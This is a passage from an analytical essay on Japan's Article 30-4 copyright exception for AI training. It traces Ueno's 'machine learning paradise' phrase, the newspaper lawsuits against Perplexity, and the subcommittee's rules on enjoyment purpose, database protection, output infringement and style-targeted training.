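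The Yomiuri Shimbun announced its suit in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August. It alleges that Perplexity copied its online articles without permission and sent users answers with similar content, infringing its rights of reproduction and public transmission. It wants the court to stop the copying and order Perplexity to delete the copies. It also claims about ¥2.168 billion in damages, and says that it lost advertising income. The company based the sum on 119,467 articles at ¥16,500 each, a figure that takes its normal licence fee into account. (This comes to about ¥1.97 billion, so the claim probably includes a further 10% for legal costs.)

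Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun announced a joint suit in the same court on 26 August, each seeking ¥2.2 billion and an injunction. They say Perplexity ignored their robots.txt files, which tell automated programs not to collect material from a website. The material it collected allegedly included Nikkei articles available only to paying subscribers and articles the Asahi had supplied to partner sites. The two companies also allege infringement of their adaptation right and unfair competition. They say Perplexity damaged their reputations by naming them as sources for answers that contained errors.

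In a footnote, Ota and Sasaki credited the phrase to Ueno's 2021 article. They wrote that the suits hint at problems in the law behind the phrase, and focused on its lack of a lawful-access requirement. In their view, Article 30-4 would cover a developer's analysis of articles even if the developer got around a paywall to reach them, but Singapore's exception would not. They added that owners of paywalled data might still have a remedy under laws on unfair competition or unauthorised computer access.

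They concluded that the current rule has value for innovation but there is room to reconsider how well it protects owners compared with foreign law. This mild criticism is a personal view, since Matsushita works at the same firm.

The suits may not settle whether Japan is a paradise for training, because the newspapers object mainly to a service that fetches their articles and sends users answers based on them. A court could find that the answers infringe without deciding whether a developer may copy the same articles to train a model. It may also have to decide which country's law governs any copying on servers outside Japan, though Japanese law is more likely to apply to answers sent to users in Japan.

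Both suits were pending in December 2025, and no judgment in either appears to have been reported since. The publishers have also not obtained the amendment they asked for in 2023. *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for practitioners (Inoue, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), still describes Article 30-4 as allowing AI training under the conditions set in 2018.

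## How Ueno qualified the phrase after generative AI

Ueno kept using the phrase after generative AI had made the rule controversial, but he qualified it. In his 2024 article on the General Understanding, he repeats that he has called Japan a "Paradise for Machine learning". He adds in a footnote that the exception, whatever one calls it, permits only the training phase and does "not in any way allow copyright infringement" in what a model generates.

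The footnote cites a column in the business newspaper Nikkei on 26 February 2024, headlined "Distinguish Between 'Generation' and 'Training' and Respond Accordingly", and the book Ueno edited with Koji Okumura, published two days later. The Legal Subcommittee held its final meeting on AI the day after the book came out, so he was publicly pressing the distinction as the committee settled its text.

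The footnote cites the 2017 column and the 2021 article for AI researchers only as sources of the phrase, not as support for the distinction. But the legal point was not new in 2024. Ueno had warned about original expression surviving in outputs at the 2019 panel, and a year later Yasuyuki Echi, the Kyoto University scholar who became his main opponent on the proviso, treated the point as obvious. Echi (2020) wrote in *AI生成物・機械学習と著作権法* ("AI-generated materials, machine learning and copyright law") that a generated film that shares Disney's creative expression infringes, whether or not the training did. So the footnote mainly guards against a misreading of the slogan and doesn't record a change in Ueno's view of the law.

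The English translation of Ueno's article appeared in February 2026 with the support of the World Intellectual Property Organization's Japan office. It reflects his position in 2024, but it gave foreign readers the phrase and its qualification together.

His opening chapter in the 2024 book suggests why he saw no need to drop the phrase. He thought both the hopes and the fears about generative AI were somewhat excessive. Government committees had been discussing computer-generated works since 1972, and one of them spent nearly eight years solely on that topic. He expected generative AI to become unremarkable soon, and he urged scholars to look calmly for a theory that stays consistent over time.

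### When training loses the exception

The document that Ueno helped write is less permissive than the footnote, which, taken alone, could suggest that everything at the training stage is lawful. The subcommittee held seven meetings between July 2023 and February 2024 and received 24,938 public comments. At the last meeting, its secretariat still suggested keeping "draft" in the title because the views were provisional.

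Under the General Understanding, a developer cannot rely on Article 30-4 if even one of its purposes is enjoyment. The clearest example is a developer who trains an existing model further so that it will output creative expression from the new training data. One way to do this would be deliberate overfitting, which means training a model so closely on its examples that it reproduces them. Article 30-4 also does not cover copying documents for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and answers from them, if the developer copies them in order to output their expression. Such a service might still rely on Article 47-5, but only for minor uses that are incidental to its search or analysis.

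The enjoyment must concern the works that the developer copies. Someone who trains an image model because they want to enjoy the pictures it generates does not have an enjoyment purpose for that reason alone.

A developer is harder to classify if it trains on a small set of works without intending to reproduce them, but its model then produces pictures strongly influenced by them. The subcommittee left this to the facts of each case. The classification depends on whether the developer aimed for outputs in which people could directly perceive the originals' creative expression.

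Ueno finds the subcommittee's position understandable because of how the Act is structured. Articles 30-4 and 47-5 both cover information analysis, but Article 47-5 has stricter conditions because it lets a service show parts of the works it analysed. If Article 30-4 also covered training meant to output those works, developers could avoid the stricter conditions.

Echi and Matsushita disagree. The statute lists information analysis as an example of use without an enjoyment purpose, and Matsushita argues that the example becomes pointless if a court must check for enjoyment anyway. He adds that copyright infringement can be a crime, so developers need to know in advance what the law allows. His example is a company that tunes a translation model on polished prose because it wants polished translations. He thinks Article 47-7 allowed such training, even though the company could be said to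 aim to output similar expression, and that the Diet did not mean to take the permission away.

The objection to the wording is fair, and the translation example shows how broadly a loose idea of "purpose" could apply. But the agency had already applied the rule in 2019 to the 3D model built from photographs, so the subcommittee did not invent it for generative AI.

### What "remarkably" does

A developer's purpose is hard to prove, so it matters what counts as evidence of it. If a model often produces pictures that share expression with its training data, an artist might argue that the developer must have wanted this.

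The draft of 20 December 2023 would have helped the artist, since it treated frequent outputs of this kind as a sign of an enjoyment purpose. In a written opinion of 2 January 2024, Ueno objected that businesses might feel unable to rely on Article 30-4 unless they took measures against at least "frequent occurrences". The subcommittee then changed the passage to require that the outputs occur "remarkably frequently".

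The added word means that the artist needs stronger evidence, and that a developer whose model sometimes reproduces a work has less reason to fear losing the exception. The subcommittee gave no figure for remarkable frequency, so a court would have to decide what qualifies, and even then it is only one factor in the inference. The subcommittee also wrote that overlapping outputs do not count against the developer if they result from users trying to imitate existing works.

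The change fits Ueno's distinction between the two stages. Without the change, training that looked lawful at the time could more easily have become infringement because of how the model later behaved.

### The dispute over databases

The proviso sets a separate limit. Everyone in the debate accepts that it covers copying a database sold for analysis. The subcommittee had to decide whether it also applies when a developer collects the same material piece by piece from a public website.

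For example, a newspaper might let readers view its articles online and also sell access to an organised version through an API, which lets programs fetch data. Under the General Understanding, a developer who skips the paid API may fall under the proviso if it copies enough from the website to reproduce the database's creative expression. The proviso may apply even before the newspaper has a database on sale, if the newspaper blocks AI crawlers, its past sales or licences suggest it is planning such a database, and the developer gets around the block. The owner's stated objection to training is not enough by itself for the proviso to apply.

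In the draft for the final meeting, the passage on blocked crawlers said that the proviso might apply but did not specify to which works. After repeated comments from Ueno, the subcommittee added the words "in relation to the relevant database work". The developer may therefore infringe the copyright in the database, but the proviso gives no claim for the individual articles.

This makes a claim much harder to bring. Japanese copyright protects a database only if someone selected or systematically arranged its contents in a creative way. The newspaper has to show that its database meets this test and is organised for analysis. It also has to show that the developer's collection reproduces the creative selection, which for news means the choice of subjects from countless events. A crawler that picked up scattered articles would probably not reproduce that selection. A freelance writer whose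 article is in the database gains nothing from the passage unless the writer also owns rights in the database. Ueno accepts, however, that an owner who can prove all this could ask a court to stop the collection before the developer has reproduced the whole database.

He defended the same position after the document came out. In a checklist published in July 2024, the agency told copyright owners that they could legally prevent unauthorised training on their works by having the works sold as part of a training database. Ueno warned that this could mislead owners, because the copyright in their own works still did not let them forbid the training.

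The underlying disagreement is about whether a market for licences can change what the law permits. At the subcommittee's December 2023 meeting, in a remark that Matsushita quotes, Ueno said it would be a problem to apply the proviso too readily just because owners were already selling licences for a use that the exception permits. An official who worked on the 2018 amendment has taken the more flexible view that the proviso might apply if licensing grew so much that analysis became, objectively, one of a work's normal uses. Matsushita accepts this possibility but thinks the bar would be high. Ueno's view follows from his inherent-limit argument, because if analysis is outside copyright, owners cannot bring it under copyright by starting to charge for it.

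### The test for outputs

Copyright owners can still sue over what a model generates. Under the usual test for infringement, the output must share the earlier work's original expression (similarity) and derive from that work (dependence).

In a case from the United States, a man gave an AI tool his own photograph and Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the tool redrew the photograph in the style of the painting. The result was obviously based on the photograph, but in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* ("Copyright issues raised by generative AI"), Tamura (2025) considers the two too dissimilar for the man to control the result through his copyright in the photograph.

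Dependence is the harder element for AI, because users rarely know what a model was trained on. Okumura would find no dependence if the model retains only a work's ideas and not its expression. Echi had rejected that approach in 2020, arguing that turning a work into parameters only changes its form mechanically, so the model still draws on the work itself.

The subcommittee's rule is closer to Echi's view. If the training data included the work, the General Understanding ordinarily presumes dependence, even if the user had never heard of the work. The user can answer that the system is technically unable to output expression from its training data, for instance because it filters its results. If the training data did not include the work and the user did not know it, the resemblance is coincidental and there is no infringement.

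A user who infringes without intent or negligence may have to stop using the output, but does not face damages or prosecution. The copyright owner might still recover a reasonable licence fee as unjust enrichment. In some circumstances the developer is liable too.

Free training therefore has a drawback later, because a developer that lawfully trains on much of the web also increases the number of works that the law presumes its customers depend on.

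Ueno hoped that technology would reduce this problem. In his February 2024 slides, he supported developing tools that prevent unlawful and harmful outputs while leaving training free, and pointed to a committee studying such tools under NEDO, a government research and development agency. The General Understanding gives companies a legal reason to adopt these tools, because a reliable filter can help a user rebut dependence and, according to one opinion recorded in a footnote, may also suggest that the developer had no enjoyment purpose. Some services already refuse prompts that name living artists. But a filter that looks only for copied expression doesn't help artists who object to a model imitating their style.

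### Targeted training

Under Ueno's distinction, copyright owners look to the output for a remedy. If the output imitates only a creator's style, the owner has no remedy there and can object only to the training, which is why targeted training became the most divisive issue.

Echi quoted Ueno's 2017 column and agreed that Article 47-7 had let a developer train on every Disney film to make new ones in the same style. But he thought Article 30-4 might not allow this, because its proviso is not limited to databases. A senior agency official had told the Diet in 2018 that the proviso also protects a work's potential future market. Echi also thought that legal action against the new films could come too late, once they were in circulation, or fail because they shared only a style with the originals.

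He put this cautiously in 2020, acknowledging that the official's answer seemed to concern only databases and that a court might limit the proviso to them. Others took up the example, and in *生成AIと著作権* ("Generative AI and copyright"), Kakinuma (2023) made it the test case for the proviso. By 2024, in a passage Matsushita quotes, Echi was saying more firmly that the proviso applies when someone singles out one owner's works and trains on all or much of them to make competing content in the same style.

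Ueno doubts this for three reasons. First, copyright does not protect a style, so sales lost to works that share only a style can hardly be an "unreasonable" prejudice to a copyright owner's interests. Second, he compares targeted training with reverse engineering, in which a programmer takes a program apart to learn how it works. Everyone agrees that Article 30-4 covers reverse engineering, and he doubts that the proviso would apply merely because the programmer then wrote a rival program using the same unprotected algorithms. Third, he worries that Echi's reading would discourage companies from developing specialised models.

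The comparison with reverse engineering seems the best of these, because it shows that Japanese law already tolerates some competition from people who copied a work to learn from it. The argument from style is weaker than it looks, because the proviso matters only when a use would otherwise be lawful and so must protect some interest beyond the ordinary right to forbid copying. Matsushita, who agrees with Ueno about the result, concedes that the proviso is meant to take account of interests that copyright would not normally protect. The worry about specialised models is a policy argument, and its strength depends on how valuable those models are compared with the work they displace.

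Matsushita's survey of the debate helps explain why scholars disagree about the proviso. Those who think training can have an enjoyment purpose tend to read the proviso narrowly, because their reading of the law already stops a developer who sets out to reproduce expression. Those who reject that idea, like Echi, tend to use the proviso to stop that developer. The two groups often reach the same result in such cases, but they differ on a developer who wants to reproduce only the style, because a broad proviso can cover that developer and an enjoyment purpose cannot.

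The subcommittee's main position in the General Understanding is that a flood of outputs sharing only a creator's style does not trigger the proviso, even if it replaces demand for the creator's work. In the next sentence, the subcommittee reports that "a certain number" of opinions held that it could. According to Ueno, this is the only place where the subcommittee put a minority view in the main text rather than in a footnote.

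The subcommittee also warned developers that a small set of works by one creator may share creative expression as well as a style, in which case training a model to output that expression would involve an enjoyment purpose. It also warned them that someone who mass-produces imitations might be liable under general tort law for harming the creator's business or personal interests, even without infringing copyright.

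In 2017 Ueno called the training in his Miyazaki example lawful without reservation. By 2024 he described such training as disputed, though he still thought it lawful if the outputs share only a style. On the subcommittee's main view, a developer could train a model to make new films with a similar mood and manner. But Article 30-4 would not cover the copying if the developer trained the model to reproduce Miyazaki's own drawings of his characters. Most of the difference from 2017 comes from the law and its interpretation rather than a change in Ueno's view, because the earlier Article 47-7 did not mention an enjoyment purpose.

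At the end of his slides, Ueno questions whether the meaning of non-enjoyment use will stay fixed. This doubt goes further than the footnote because it applies to training as well as outputs. He says it leads back to the basic question of which uses copyright should control. If lawmakers came to regard training on an artist's work as one of its ordinary uses, the inherent-limit argument would no longer justify letting developers train on it for free. Ueno does not say what kind of development would change the answer.
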